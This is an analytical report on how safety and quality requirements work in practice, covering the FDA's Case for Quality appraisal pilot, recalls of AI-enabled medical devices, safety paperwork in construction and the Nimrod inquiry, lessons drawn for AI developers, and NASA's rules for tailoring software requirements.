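1. The site applied, and the FDA accepted it only if an inspection or audit in the past five years had ended with no action or voluntary action.
2. The site paid the CMMI Institute for an appraisal, which was supposed to happen within 90 days of enrolment.
3. At least two appraisers spent up to a week interviewing staff and watching them work, with some review of documents. They covered 11 of the model's 25 practice areas, such as planning, version control and the role of senior managers.
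4. Staff could confirm or dispute the findings. The site received detailed results and the FDA received summary scores.
5. The site sent the FDA performance figures every quarter and had another appraisal after a year.

The FDA withheld the appraisal questions from companies so that they wouldn't create new paperwork in response. Companies still prepared as if for an inspection, and appraisers needed about a day to convince staff that the appraisal wasn't one.

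In return, the FDA stopped routine inspections of participating sites and waived some of the inspections it normally makes before approving a high-risk device. As of a 2019 update, it had waived 45 routine inspections and four pre-approval inspections. It also shortened the paperwork for manufacturing changes to high-risk devices and aimed to review those changes in five business days instead of 30 calendar days. The agency kept its right to inspect a site "for cause" (after a sign of danger) and to take action if a company would not fix a safety problem.

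The pilot left out important subjects, including suppliers, servicing and design practices, although a few of its practice areas touched on design. It also omitted the model's section on risk management. The FDA reasoned that these companies had clean records, that its reviewers already examined risk assessments for each product, and that another section would show whether the results reached the factory floor. But Janic notes in *Recommended FDA report* that the 2011 analysis traced more than half of recalls to failures in product design and the control of manufacturing processes, and the pilot examined manufacturing much more closely than design.

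### What the pilot measured

By June 2019 the pilot had 46 active sites belonging to 23 companies. The organizations that produced its results all had some stake in its success. The FDA ran the pilot and reported on it, MDIC (2019) released the report for public comment on the agency's behalf, and the CMMI Institute, which sold the appraisals, surveyed the participants.

| Result | Who supplied it |
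|---|---|
| 85% of 236 people surveyed saw direct value to product quality, and none reported a bad experience | CMMI Institute |
| Reviewers finished 66% of 98 change notices in under five business days | FDA |
| 55% of those changes had a direct or indirect benefit for product quality | FDA, from companies' notices |
| One site increased its production capacity fourfold, and several reported fewer defects | Participating companies |
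| Three for-cause inspections found no violations | FDA investigators |

The inspections come closest to an independent check. Investigators made two routine visits in addition to the three for-cause ones, because they hadn't been told in time that the sites were exempt. They found nothing wrong on the routine visits either. These results are mildly reassuring, but the FDA had picked these plants for their clean records.

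The pilot did not compare injuries or recalls at participating sites with those elsewhere, so its effect on harm is unknown. Ontario's surgical checklist is a reason for caution, since near-universal reported use there came with no significant fall in deaths. The FDA reports that 882 high-risk patients received treatment because of faster reviews, but that benefit came from getting devices to people sooner and would exist even if the appraisals had improved nothing.

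The appraisals did show that, under the old system, companies ran CAPA, the process meant to solve problems, more to demonstrate compliance than to solve them. FDA officials called it a "high-burden documentation system", a complaint that also comes up in heavy industry. When the FDA invited sites to send whatever performance figures they used, many sent counts of open and closed CAPA files because they assumed the agency wanted those. They sent figures such as scrap rates and the share of products made correctly the first time only after the FDA changed the form.

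But one result favours the old rules. In the first six appraisals, every site reached the expected level in two practice areas, though their scores in other areas varied. Both areas closely matched what the FDA already inspected under its design and production rules. The most likely explanation is that years of inspection had made companies good at what investigators checked. The FDA responded by raising the level it tested in both areas for new participants who agreed.

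### Lower demands or better-aimed ones

Companies were open about wanting less regulation as well as better quality. A Boston Scientific director's four reasons for joining included easier dealings with the FDA and product improvement, according to Axendia's *CDRH Case for Quality Voluntary Medical Device Manufacturing and Product Quality Pilot* (2018). Participants put the cost of a conventional inspection or audit at $140,000 to $350,000, and that of an appraisal at under $80,000. Even so, Mulero (2018) reported in *Cost Concerns Loom Over Success of CDRH Quality Device Manufacturing Pilot Program* that some small firms dropped out early over the cost. One participant left after a year because the regulatory benefits were worth little to it.

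The comments that companies sent in 2022 on plans for a permanent programme show the same mixture. *Stakeholders seek tweaks to FDA's voluntary improvement program guidance* (Craven, 2022) reports that Becton Dickinson called an end to routine and pre-market inspections a potentially major incentive, and that Boston Scientific did not want a fixed requirement for yearly appraisals. Medtronic instead warned that if the FDA looked for higher scores each year, companies would stop exposing their weak areas to appraisers, which would have been a return to the behaviour the programme was supposed to end.

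The programme became permanent in 2021. MD+DI's *Case for Quality Shifts from Pilot to Full Program* (2021) gives results, such as a 27% cut in the time to close complaints, that again came from participants. Citeline's *The Case For Quality* reports that a panel of quality specialists later agreed that the programme would raise quality across the industry, but their agreement measures acceptability rather than effectiveness.

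The FDA's terms also became less generous. In *Fostering Medical Device Improvement* (2023), the agency keeps its full authority to make routine inspections and says only that it "may consider" appraisals when planning them. It now aims to review quality-related manufacturing changes within 10 calendar days and moves of production to another site within 25 calendar days. The pilot's target for site moves was 10 business days.

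Participants can still leave items out of their submissions. For example, a company changing a manufacturing process does not have to describe how it will monitor and control the new process, or give the statistical reasoning behind its sampling. The FDA justifies this by saying that appraisers will have looked at the site's ability to control its processes. But under the same guidance, appraisers do not assess whether a company complies with the rules. The FDA is accepting evidence that a site is generally competent in place of evidence about the particular change, which does weaken the requirements on paper, though to a limited extent.

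The industry seems to have welcomed both lower demands and better-aimed ones. The appraisals were better aimed because appraisers watched people work without giving them the questions in advance, which makes box-ticking harder than in an inspection of records. In return for agreeing to this, companies faced lower demands. That was probably a reasonable trade for companies with good records, with for-cause inspections still in place. Nobody has shown that it made patients safer, and the pilot's results don't show how companies with poor records would behave under the same terms.

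### Silverman's case for compliance

Steve Silverman helped start the Case for Quality while he was at the FDA. After leaving, he argued that the industry should also treat plain compliance as a good goal. In *The Case For Quality*, he observes that many device makers struggle just to comply. He thinks helping them comply would "almost certainly" mean fewer defective devices and fewer recalls, and would free the FDA to find and fix other problems.

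Silverman also doubts that most companies can aim for anything other than compliance. When he asks manufacturers to define quality, they often describe very good compliance. The FDA's *Case for Quality* promises that investment in quality will pay for itself through fewer complaints and lower costs, but Silverman says executives find that return hard to quantify, while they can easily see what a competitor's penalties cost.

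Silverman gives no data for his prediction about recalls. His argument is strongest for companies the pilot excluded. A plant that doesn't reliably investigate complaints needs someone to make it do so, and a friendly appraisal with no minimum score is unlikely to be enough. He still calls quality the "North Star" and credits the Case for Quality with finding requirements that do no good. So his position is fairly close to the FDA's, which also treats compliance as the baseline. They differ mainly over how many companies have reached it.

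### The 2026 rule

On 2 February 2026 the FDA replaced most of Part 820 with an international standard, ISO 13485:2016. The FDA's *Quality and Compliance (Medical Devices)* describes the change and the new inspection procedure that came with it. When the agency proposed the rule, it called the old and new requirements "substantially similar" overall. Companies still have to control their designs, check their suppliers, investigate complaints and correct faults.

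The duties do change in some ways. The old regulation mentioned risk analysis only in connection with design validation, while the standard applies risk-based decisions across the whole quality system, including suppliers and training. Companies that sell abroad can also work to one set of requirements instead of two. Investigators can now ask for a company's internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the old regulation mostly let companies withhold. This gives the FDA better evidence, but it also gives companies a reason to word their audits cautiously.

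The revision therefore neither lowered the requirements to please industry nor adopted the thinking behind the Case for Quality. While the rule was still a proposal, Silverman pointed out that ISO 13485 contains no mention of quality as something beyond compliance.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Nearly all AI-enabled devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route does not require companies to test the device prospectively, meaning on new patients in a study planned beforehand. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined whether devices without reported clinical testing were more likely to be recalled.

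Researchers matched 950 AI-enabled devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the events. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate that earlier research found for all 510(k) devices. Still, an estimated 96.6% of devices had no recall in their first year.

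The researchers sorted the devices by whether their FDA summaries reported a prospective trial, a test on existing patient data, or no clinical validation. After adjusting for company type, medical specialty and clearance period, they found that devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

This doesn't prove that validation would have prevented the recalls. A company may have tested its device without the summary mentioning it. Recalls also depend on how hard a company looks for faults and how many people use the product, which may help explain why publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure for fast launches could be the reason, but did not test this. A US health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency could not confirm the study's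 numbers.

A newer study makes the link look less certain. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, including 43 that companies had recalled. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times as high as those with published studies, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. The results of the two studies are in the same direction but differ in how strong the link is.

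Even so, the recalls show that a device can meet the FDA's requirements for clearance and then give wrong measurements within months. A company could honestly do everything the 510(k) route required without running a prospective trial, because the list did not include one, so these failures need not have involved tailoring or box-ticking. Lee and colleagues propose requiring such a trial, or granting clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. Either change would make the rules stricter, and companies would probably like it much less than they liked the appraisals.

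The Case for Quality pilot offered no faster reviews for 510(k) devices. In 2022 an industry coalition asked the FDA to extend the programme's pre-market incentives to these devices. If the FDA did so without also requiring more clinical evidence, it would ease its review of AI products based on how well a company runs its factory, even though the recalls mostly involved what the products measured or diagnosed.

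## Safety paperwork in heavy industry and military aviation

FDA officials complained that device makers ran their problem-solving process mostly to produce documents. Drew Rae, David Provan, David Weber and Sidney Dekker, who study building sites, mines and utilities, called this kind of effort "safety clutter" in a 2018 paper. They used the term for procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but don't make the work safer.

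Rae and Provan later distinguished "safety work", which is what an organisation does to manage and demonstrate safety, from "the safety of work", which is whether it prevents harm. *Decluttering Safety* (Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to Australian construction. The industry employs 9% of the country's workers but had 23% of its work-related deaths in 2023, after decades of safety procedures. Building work would be more dangerous than most jobs under any system, so those figures don't prove that the procedures failed, but they do explain why people in the industry want to know which procedures are worth their time.

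### How clutter builds up

One of the three mechanisms the 2018 paper describes is over-specification, where a company writes out a simple precaution in so much detail that it becomes a burden. Australian builders write a "safe work method statement" that sets out the hazards of a job and how to control them. A union representative described 32-page statements to Lim and colleagues, and said it was hard to remember anything after the first few pages.

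Another mechanism is duplication, which an employers' representative said can follow from over-specification. Method statements had grown to between 60 and 90 pages and nobody read them, so companies added a short card, often called a "Take 5", on which workers assess the hazards before they start. Workers now have to deal with both documents, even though they serve the same purpose.

A second safety check is useful if it can catch an error that the first one missed, which is unlikely when the same tired worker fills in both forms. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, point out that highly reliable organisations sometimes give people overlapping duties so that they can check each other's work. The surgical checklist has staff confirm the patient's identity twice for the same reason. Rae is therefore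 too quick to argue, in the podcast episode *What is safety clutter*, that when two activities perform the same function, at least one of them must be unnecessary.

The third mechanism is generalisation, where a company applies a rule outside the setting that needed it. Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, in *Safety clutter*, give the example of office staff who have to follow the same protocols as field workers in dangerous jobs. myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it* quotes a warning that even deliberate simplification is likely to produce more generalisation instead of less activity. For example, if a company replaced separate footwear rules for its offices, warehouses and building sites with a single rule requiring steel-capped boots, the list would be two lines shorter, but office staff would have to wear boots they don't need.

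Clutter persists because adding a rule is easier than removing one. After an accident, managers are under pressure to act, and adding a rule is a visible way to do so. Events rarely prompt them to remove rules. Rae and colleagues found that none of the organisations they studied demanded evidence before adding a safety activity. But a manager who removes one may have to explain that decision after the next accident.

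One contractor told Lim and colleagues about a company that had fitted its vehicles with trackers and could see where every driver was in real time, but still made drivers complete the journey form it had used before the trackers. Outside auditors also add paperwork. Another contractor had four or five auditors review its system in one year, each with different views on what the system should contain.

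### Deciding what counts as clutter

The 2018 paper is mainly a theory of how clutter accumulates, supported by examples from the organisations studied. Lim and colleagues list it among studies that consulted frontline workers or looked at only one organisation. The examples make the three mechanisms believable, but they can't show how much of a typical safety programme is clutter or how many injuries clutter causes.

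Rae and his co-authors propose three tests for identifying clutter, which they call contribution, confidence and consensus. These cover, roughly, how much an activity contributes to safe work, how confident people are about that contribution, and how far they agree. Only the first test concerns effectiveness. The others come close to measuring acceptability because they concern what people believe, so a check that prevents deaths can still fail both.

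Workers' beliefs are least reliable about rare disasters. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a gas check prevents an explosion that would otherwise happen once in a thousand years at each site. If a site dropped the check, a worker with a 30-year career there would have a 97% chance of never seeing an explosion. That worker could honestly report that the check never did anything. Asking fifty colleagues at the same site would add almost nothing, because they have all seen the same uneventful years. Yet without the check, an industry with a thousand such sites would have about one explosion a year.

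Workers are much better placed to judge whether a procedure could work at all. Lim and colleagues mention forms that nobody reviews or uses once they are completed, and the workers who fill them in may know this. In the podcast interview *Audits, Culture, and the Reality of Workplace Safety*, Australian safety researcher Ben Hutchinson summarised for Kell a study of Take 5 cards at a large utility. Workers often filled in a week's cards in advance, or completed them afterwards to justify what they were going to do anyway. They can tell without accident statistics that a card completed on Monday can't identify a hazard that appears on Thursday.

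Workers may call a check pointless because nobody reads the form, which is good evidence against the requirement, or because nothing has ever gone wrong where they work, which is weak evidence. A survey that only measures whether workers find a requirement useful will not distinguish between these reasons.

Raheemy and colleagues (June 2026) distinguish two kinds of safety clutter, after holding three focus groups with experienced safety staff and observing work at 11 active construction sites. They treat clutter as waste within an activity, so the activity itself may still be worth keeping. "Conditional" clutter is a useful activity that a company has made excessive, irrelevant to the job or hard to use. "Pure" clutter has little value however well people do it. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) gives the example of using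 total injury rates to predict serious injuries, which the evidence doesn't support. Companies can drop pure clutter, but they would lose protection if they dropped conditional clutter instead of repairing it.

### What safety auditors look at

In *Audit masquerade* (2024), Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae used internal audit reports from one large organisation to test whether auditors can tell if a procedure is working. According to the podcast The Safety of Work, they examined 327 corrective actions, the fixes that auditors had told the organisation to make.

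Hutchinson told Kell that the audits "virtually never" dealt with the direct sources of harm, even when they were meant to cover the organisation's most serious risks. Auditors examined the vehicle management plan when the danger was vehicles hitting people, and the permit for working at height when the danger was falls. They were good at checking that a plan existed and had been signed recently, but they seldom looked at how people and machinery moved around the site.

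Some auditors replied that they were only supposed to check documents, and that inspections cover the physical hazards. This is a fair defence if everyone understands that division of work. Correcting a vehicle plan can also make a site safer, if the new plan changes where people walk. But directors who see a clean audit may assume that someone has tested whether the controls work. Hutchinson suggests asking a company's board what it thinks its audits do, and then checking whether the audits do that.

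Some documents serve mainly to let work begin, and Hutchinson calls these "enabling devices". For example, a client may require a builder to submit an emergency response plan before starting work. Writing the plan could lead the builder to rehearse a rescue, but the builder meets the client's requirement just by submitting it.

Companies also prepare for audits. In later interviews, auditors described sites that put on a show for the day, chose what the auditor would see, or had stopped all work when the auditor came. *Weighing the pig never made it heavier* (2011) had already argued that auditing safety systems in Australia had become a ritual.

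The evidence against audits has limits. The 327 actions came from a single organisation, and Hutchinson says he took up the subject after a bad experience with an auditor. He also searched thousands of accident reports for the role of audits and found only 58 that used the word, so those reports can't show how often a poor audit contributes to an accident. He now thinks audits probably do more good than harm.

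### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft of a type in service since 1969, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated for the British government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that fuel had escaped, probably from an overflow during refuelling or a leaking joint, and reached a very hot air duct in a bay with no fire detector or extinguisher.

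The Ministry of Defence had required a safety case for the aircraft, meaning a written argument, backed by evidence, that it was acceptably safe to fly. BAE Systems, which supported the aircraft, did most of the analysis. The ministry's Nimrod project team commissioned the work and had to accept it. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

BAE's engineers divided the aircraft into zones, looked for hazards in each and then assessed how likely and how serious each hazard was. They listed the danger of fuel meeting the hot duct as Hazard H73 but never assessed it properly. When BAE presented its work in 2004, it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", including H73. Many had only a vague recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had deliberately kept the scale of the unfinished work from its customer and given the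 impression that the job was complete.

The project team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself. It rated H73 "tolerable" on the basis that a fuel leak there was improbable, although the fleet's records showed that fuel leaks were a regular problem.

Each of the later checks could have caught this. The project team had given the job to a fairly junior official with little supervision, and it signed off BAE's work without asking hard questions. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He thought these failures happened because nearly everyone assumed that an aircraft with more than thirty years of service was "safe anyway", and so treated the safety case as a formality.

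The Nimrod case shows the flaw in using confidence and consensus to identify clutter. Many of the people producing the safety case would presumably have agreed that it didn't make the aircraft safer, and as they carried it out, they were right. Haddon-Cave nevertheless considered it the best opportunity to prevent the accident, because a competent assessment of H73 would have exposed the danger. He knew which hazard to look for, but BAE's engineers had already found and recorded it, so they didn't need hindsight to assess it.

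None of this weakened the written requirement. Nobody asked permission to skip the safety case. A formal request would at least have made someone decide whether to refuse it.

Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk, and he wanted the people who ran and flew the aircraft to do more of the work instead of sending it to contractors. He proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that authors wouldn't start by assuming the aircraft was safe. He also called for a strong, independent airworthiness regulator, and the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. Engineers could welcome the shorter documents, but they would also face a reviewer with more power to reject them.

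### Does removing clutter prevent injuries?

The 2025 paper by Lim and colleagues at RMIT University in Melbourne draws on interviews with 18 people from across Australian construction. Nine worked for contractors, and the others came from clients, regulators, trade unions, an employers' association and a consultancy. This spread makes the complaints about paperwork harder to dismiss, because builders have an obvious interest in reducing it and several large ones helped fund the research. A union representative and a regulator made some of the sharpest complaints.

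SHINe, the industry network behind the research, describes the findings as the basis for an industry-led effort to remove clutter, but the research does not show that removing clutter reduces injuries. Lim and colleagues write that the consequences of removing supposed clutter "remain empirically untested", and they warn that companies could remove something that protects people. A year later, Raheemy and colleagues still wanted more evidence of a direct causal link between clutter and serious injuries or deaths. They also cite Wang and colleagues (2021), who found that stricter safety policy can reduce accidents, though with diminishing returns when regulation becomes excessive.

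Removing clutter is harmless by definition, but it improves safety only if people then do the remaining items better. Supervisors who save an hour on forms might spend it checking scaffolding or catching up with the schedule. The case for decluttering depends on which they do, and that can't be learned from interviews about how annoying the forms are.

Researchers could settle this with a trial in which building sites, in random order, drop a set of procedures, much as the Norwegian hospitals introduced the surgical checklist. Deaths are too rare to measure in a small trial, but observers could record whether guardrails and other direct protections were in place. Raheemy and colleagues cite research that traces most serious construction accidents to missing or inadequate direct protections, or to work plans that were missing or not followed. Kell, a former construction boss who now sells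 a safety-reward app, recalls a site that would have failed this check. Its managers proudly showed him folders of complete paperwork while the edge of the deck outside had no handrail.

Cutting safety work to save time is different from removing clutter, though the two can look alike. Kroll and colleagues cite the submarine USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 people on board. The US Navy had left safety-critical work out of the submarine's planned overhaul because it wanted the vessel back in service sooner during the Cold War, and it had not found that the work was useless. Investigators have never agreed on why the submarine sank, so no one knows whether the omitted work would have saved it.

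### What Kroll and colleagues conclude for AI

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers are repeating several of these mistakes. The "AUC" in their title is a common measure of how well a model separates one category from another. They think developers too often treat scores like this, and documents about them, as evidence that a whole system is safe. A model can pass every test and still cause harm because of how an organisation uses it.

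Kroll and colleagues object to documents that have no connection to any decision, but they still want developers to keep records. Investigators need to trace a failure back to the decision that caused it, and software teams often record such decisions poorly. A model's published description can help if someone must read it before release and can act on what it reveals, but it adds to the clutter if a team writes it afterwards to satisfy a policy. Kroll and colleagues also note that there are many competing formats for documenting AI systems but little research on whether any of them makes systems safer.

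They have a similar complaint about checklists, which they regard as tools for finding and discussing risks, but which they say people in computing often treat as proof that a product meets a standard once completed. They ask what use a checklist is if nothing happens to a team that ignores it, and what use a security test is if executives routinely release products that fail. Engineers have little reason to resist a long list that can't stop them from doing anything, so high acceptability may be a sign that the list is unenforced.

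Two of their examples show how an organisation can get around even a binding check. Boeing argued to regulators that a new flight system on its 737 MAX was safe because a similar system had worked on a military tanker. The two versions differed in important ways, and fatal crashes followed. As with the Nimrod, a good service record took the place of an assessment of the actual danger. At Silicon Valley Bank, a test by risk staff showed that the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates, and the bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. It collapsed about two and a half years later. An AI company could similarly revise a safety threshold after a model fails to meet it.

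Appointing an internal critic doesn't necessarily help. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when others saw the role as a formality. A critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. QinetiQ had the title of independent adviser on the Nimrod, but it wasn't an effective check because it hadn't read the reports.

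Their most practical suggestion comes from site reliability engineering, a software discipline used by large internet companies. Each service has an "error budget", an agreed limit on how much it can fail. A service with a 99.9% availability target can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it exceeds that, the team delays new features until the service is stable again. Executives can usually overrule the delay, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. Engineers and managers agree on the limit before anyone knows which launch it will delay, so it is harder to argue for loosening it under pressure.

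Error budgets work partly because outages lose the company money and customers. Many harms from AI fall on other people, and Kroll and colleagues accept that a company is unlikely to bind itself this way when safety conflicts with its interests. In those cases, they think the pressure has to come from regulation. Their argument rests on disasters they picked to illustrate organisational failures, so it is hard to know how often the same failures do no harm. Hutchinson told Kell that the warning signs investigators find after a disaster are present in organisations every day, for years beforehand. Most of those organisations never have a disaster, so finding empty paperwork at an AI company would show that its checks are weak, but not that an accident is close.

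## NASA's rules for tailoring software requirements

NASA expects its software teams to drop requirements that don't suit their project, but the teams must first give a reason, describe the risk and get signatures from officials outside the project.

NASA's software requirements are in a directive called NPR 7150.2. The current revision (NASA, 2022), which expires in March 2027, covers software from the first plans to retirement. A handbook explains each requirement, and a companion document, NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022), adds rules for checking software and making it safe. NASA calls the whole process of seeking relief from a requirement "tailoring", so the term includes waivers.

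### How many requirements apply

NASA's *Requirements Mapping Matrix*, a table at the back of the directive, lists 100 requirements for projects. An X shows that a requirement applies to a class of software by default, and a blank makes it optional. Counting the X's gives these totals:

| Class | Typical software | Requirements that apply |
|---|---|---|
| A | Life support or launch abort on a crewed spacecraft | 100 |
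| B | Control of an uncrewed lander or rover | 100 |
| C | CubeSats (very small satellites) and mission data analysis | 92 |
| D | Basic science and engineering design | 64 |
| E | Early design concepts | 12 |
| F | Business and office computing | 65 |

These totals are upper limits, because some requirements apply only under certain conditions, such as when the software could cause an accident. The requirements also differ greatly in size, which the totals don't show. One brings in the safety rules of the 65-page companion standard. Another has 12 parts, such as starting up in a known safe state and making an operator take two separate actions to override a function.

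Class C omits eight of the hundred requirements. Four concern independent verification and validation, in which a separate team re-examines the software, and another requires the developer to hold an outside rating. So the first requirements dropped are mostly outside checks on the developer, which are expensive but harder to fake than a form.

Class D omits 28 more requirements, including all three on peer review, in which colleagues inspect each other's plans and code, and the one on managing software risks. It keeps seven of the eight on configuration management, which covers tracking versions and controlling changes. This looks a little like what hospitals did when they kept the items to verify and removed the ones to discuss.

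However, NASA sets the length of the list by how much depends on the software, and it kept the main protections against accidents for Class D. Safety-critical Class D software must still meet all four special requirements for safety-critical software. One of them requires tests showing that each condition in a decision in the code can change that decision's outcome by itself. Work can also continue where a requirement is left blank. For example, Class D projects aren't required to turn the software's design into code, but they could hardly avoid doing so.

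NASA sometimes removes requirements for everyone as well. NASA retired 22 of them in the previous revision, in 2019.

### From classification to signature

A project manager starts by classifying each piece of software, and has to choose the higher class if two seem to fit. The manager also works with the safety organisation to decide whether the software is safety-critical. According to the handbook, NASA uses both decisions to set the minimum list of requirements.

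The software's classification probably matters more than any later request for relief from specific requirements. Putting software in Class D instead of Class C removes 28 requirements without the project having to request relief. A manager who is short of money therefore has a reason to choose the lower class. To guard against this, the officials who approve tailoring also check the classification against the written definitions, and NASA's chief engineer settles disputes. If the software is later used for a more important job, the manager has to move it up a class and meet the extra requirements.

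The project then fills in the matrix by committing to each requirement marked with an X in its column, marking it as not applicable or asking for relief. A request for relief must include the reason, an evaluation of the risk and references to the supporting material. The manager formally accepts the risk. If the change could endanger people, those people, or someone speaking for them, must formally agree too.

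The request next goes to a "technical authority", an official who is responsible for the requirement but doesn't run the project. Engineering and safety authorities both review the changes, and information security officials also review those that involve cybersecurity. According to NASA's handbook, this is to make sure they all agree with the risk. They can refuse the request, and they must confirm that anything marked "not applicable" really is irrelevant or impossible to apply, so a project can't use that label to avoid asking for a waiver.

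Officials at NASA's regional centres can approve changes to 98 of the 100 requirements. Headquarters must approve changes to the other two, which cover the outside rating for developers and independent verification and validation. NASA evidently didn't want local officials to waive its main outside checks. For the 98, the approver is outside the project but may belong to the same centre, and so may share its interest in keeping a mission on schedule.

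One requirement has a weaker safeguard. Safety-critical code must have a cyclomatic complexity of 15 or less, which roughly means that no component should have more than 15 independent paths through it. The requirement allows either the technical authority or the project manager to waive this limit with a written reason, so a project can approve its own exception through its manager.

### What the matrix can prove

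NASA's list is more acceptable to engineers than a fixed list of 100 items would be, since a CubeSat team doesn't have to argue about rules written for crewed spacecraft. But asking for relief from a requirement takes work, so a busy team might instead mark a minor one as met and do very little about it. That would weaken the list in practice, and there would be no waiver to show it.

The matrix can't show this, because it records what a project plans to do. It was called a "compliance matrix" until the 2019 revision, according to *Changes in NPR 7150.2D*, a page from NASA's Langley centre. The new name is more accurate, but NASA still treats the completed matrix as part of its evidence of compliance, along with audits, reviews and surveys.

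NASA's assurance staff are supposed to check the work itself. A handbook table lists their tasks alongside the software requirements. For example, when a project must compare buying software with developing it, they confirm that the project evaluated both options. Headquarters can also order appraisals of selected requirements. These checks could expose box-ticking, but their existence doesn't show how often they do.

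### One requirement on two spacecraft

Requirement SWE-032 concerns the organisation that writes the software. It uses CMMI, the family of maturity models behind the FDA's appraisals of device makers. Unlike the FDA, NASA sets a minimum score for organisations that write its most important software.

Suppose a company is writing life-support software for a crewed vehicle. The software is Class A, so the company needs a current rating of Level 3 or higher from a certified appraiser. If it has only Level 2, the project can look for another supplier, wait for the company to improve or ask for relief from the requirement. In its request, the project might offer extra code inspections to make up for the lower rating. The chief engineer's office and the safety office at headquarters would have to approve the request, and because lives depend on the software, the astronauts or their representatives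 would have to accept the risk.

If a university writes the software for a CubeSat that will measure dust in the upper atmosphere, NASA's definitions put that software in Class C, where the cell for SWE-032 is blank. The university therefore needs no rating, and nobody has to write a justification or sign anything. The university still has to plan the work, test the software against its requirements and track defects, among other things.

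In theory, the second project has lost some protection, because a rating might have revealed that the university's developers were badly organised. But a rating would cost money that a small mission may not have, and a failure would probably lose some data rather than a crew. A rating also measures how an organisation works in general, so it can't show that a particular program is correct. Dropping the requirement seems reasonable here, and NASA did so for every project in the class before any one team had a deadline to meet.

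### The space shuttle's waivers

The best-known evidence on NASA waivers comes from the space shuttle and mostly concerns hardware. In a review after the 1986 *Challenger* accident, the National Academies described how NASA sorted parts by the worst effect of a failure. NASA's policy was not to fly with parts on a "critical items list", which included those whose failure could destroy the shuttle or kill the crew. It flew with them under waivers, each backed by a written reason for keeping the part.

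Any rocket has some parts like this, so no shuttle could fully meet the rule, and waivers became a normal part of flying. About 6,000 were in force when *Columbia* broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven. Most had been in place since a purge that followed *Challenger*, according to *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, a Space.com article. It reports that safety advocates thought there were too many old waivers for managers to understand all the risks they were accepting at each launch. A team that investigated a serious engine malfunction on a 1999 flight had already warned that the waiver process hid those risks from managers.

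Written reasons and signatures alone don't make a waiver system safe, since the shuttle program had both for its waivers. Someone could have judged each waiver acceptable without considering the combined effect of thousands of them. The number of waivers doesn't establish that they caused the loss of *Columbia*, and many may have covered trivial defects.

The people granting the waivers also had a conflict of interest because they were responsible for the shuttle's budget and schedule. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *CAIB recommendations* (2003) therefore called for an independent engineering authority responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them. Warwick's report in the magazine Flight International quotes board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins". NASA gave the job to its chief engineer's office. In a status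 report published by SpaceRef, a task group that reviewed the change approved of it because the authority would be free of the programme's budget and schedule pressures.

NASA's current software rules keep that separation. They also require projects to archive their approved matrices, which should make old decisions easier to find. But the directive's section on tailoring sets no expiry date for approved relief from requirements, so a later manager could still inherit decisions that nobody has reviewed for years.

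### Starliner

A more recent case shows what can happen when nobody knows a requirement is unmet. Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024. Five thrusters failed during the approach, and for a time the capsule could not move forward or fully control its position. The crew and mission control recovered four of the thrusters and docked, but NASA later brought the capsule home without the astronauts. In February 2026 NASA released an investigation report and put the flight in its most serious category of mishap, though nobody was hurt.

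NASA required the capsule's propulsion system to keep working after any two faults during the engine burns that bring it out of orbit, but the system couldn't do this. SpaceQ's *starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) lists this as a design flaw that dated from early development but that nobody identified until shortly before the crewed launch. A waiver procedure couldn't have helped during those years, because people only request a waiver when they know they aren't meeting a requirement.

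NASA knew that some thrusters had failed on both earlier test flights, and that tests before the first flight in 2019 had shown they might get hotter than their approved limits. It accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the problem. Investigators concluded that this had misrepresented how serious the problem was, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*. Some staff also felt that they had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. An approval procedure depends on putting the burden of proof on whoever wants the exception, and here it seems to have shifted to the people with doubts.

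Investigators also blamed a "hands-off" contract that limited what NASA learned about the capsule. The software directive likewise binds contractors only as far as their contracts specify. NASA and Boeing had earlier investigated two coding errors on the 2019 flight and found technical and organisational problems in Boeing's work. Those findings aren't evidence that anyone had tailored out a check that would have caught the errors.

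### The missing comparison

None of this evidence links software tailoring to failure rates. The shuttle and Starliner cases show how risk acceptance can go wrong, but not how often projects drop the same requirements and succeed.

Comparing classes wouldn't settle the question either. CubeSats have fewer requirements than crewed spacecraft, but they also have smaller budgets, cheaper parts and less experienced teams. If they failed more often, the shorter list might not be the main reason. A better study would look at projects in the same class whose teams asked for relief from the same requirement, and compare those that got it with those that didn't.

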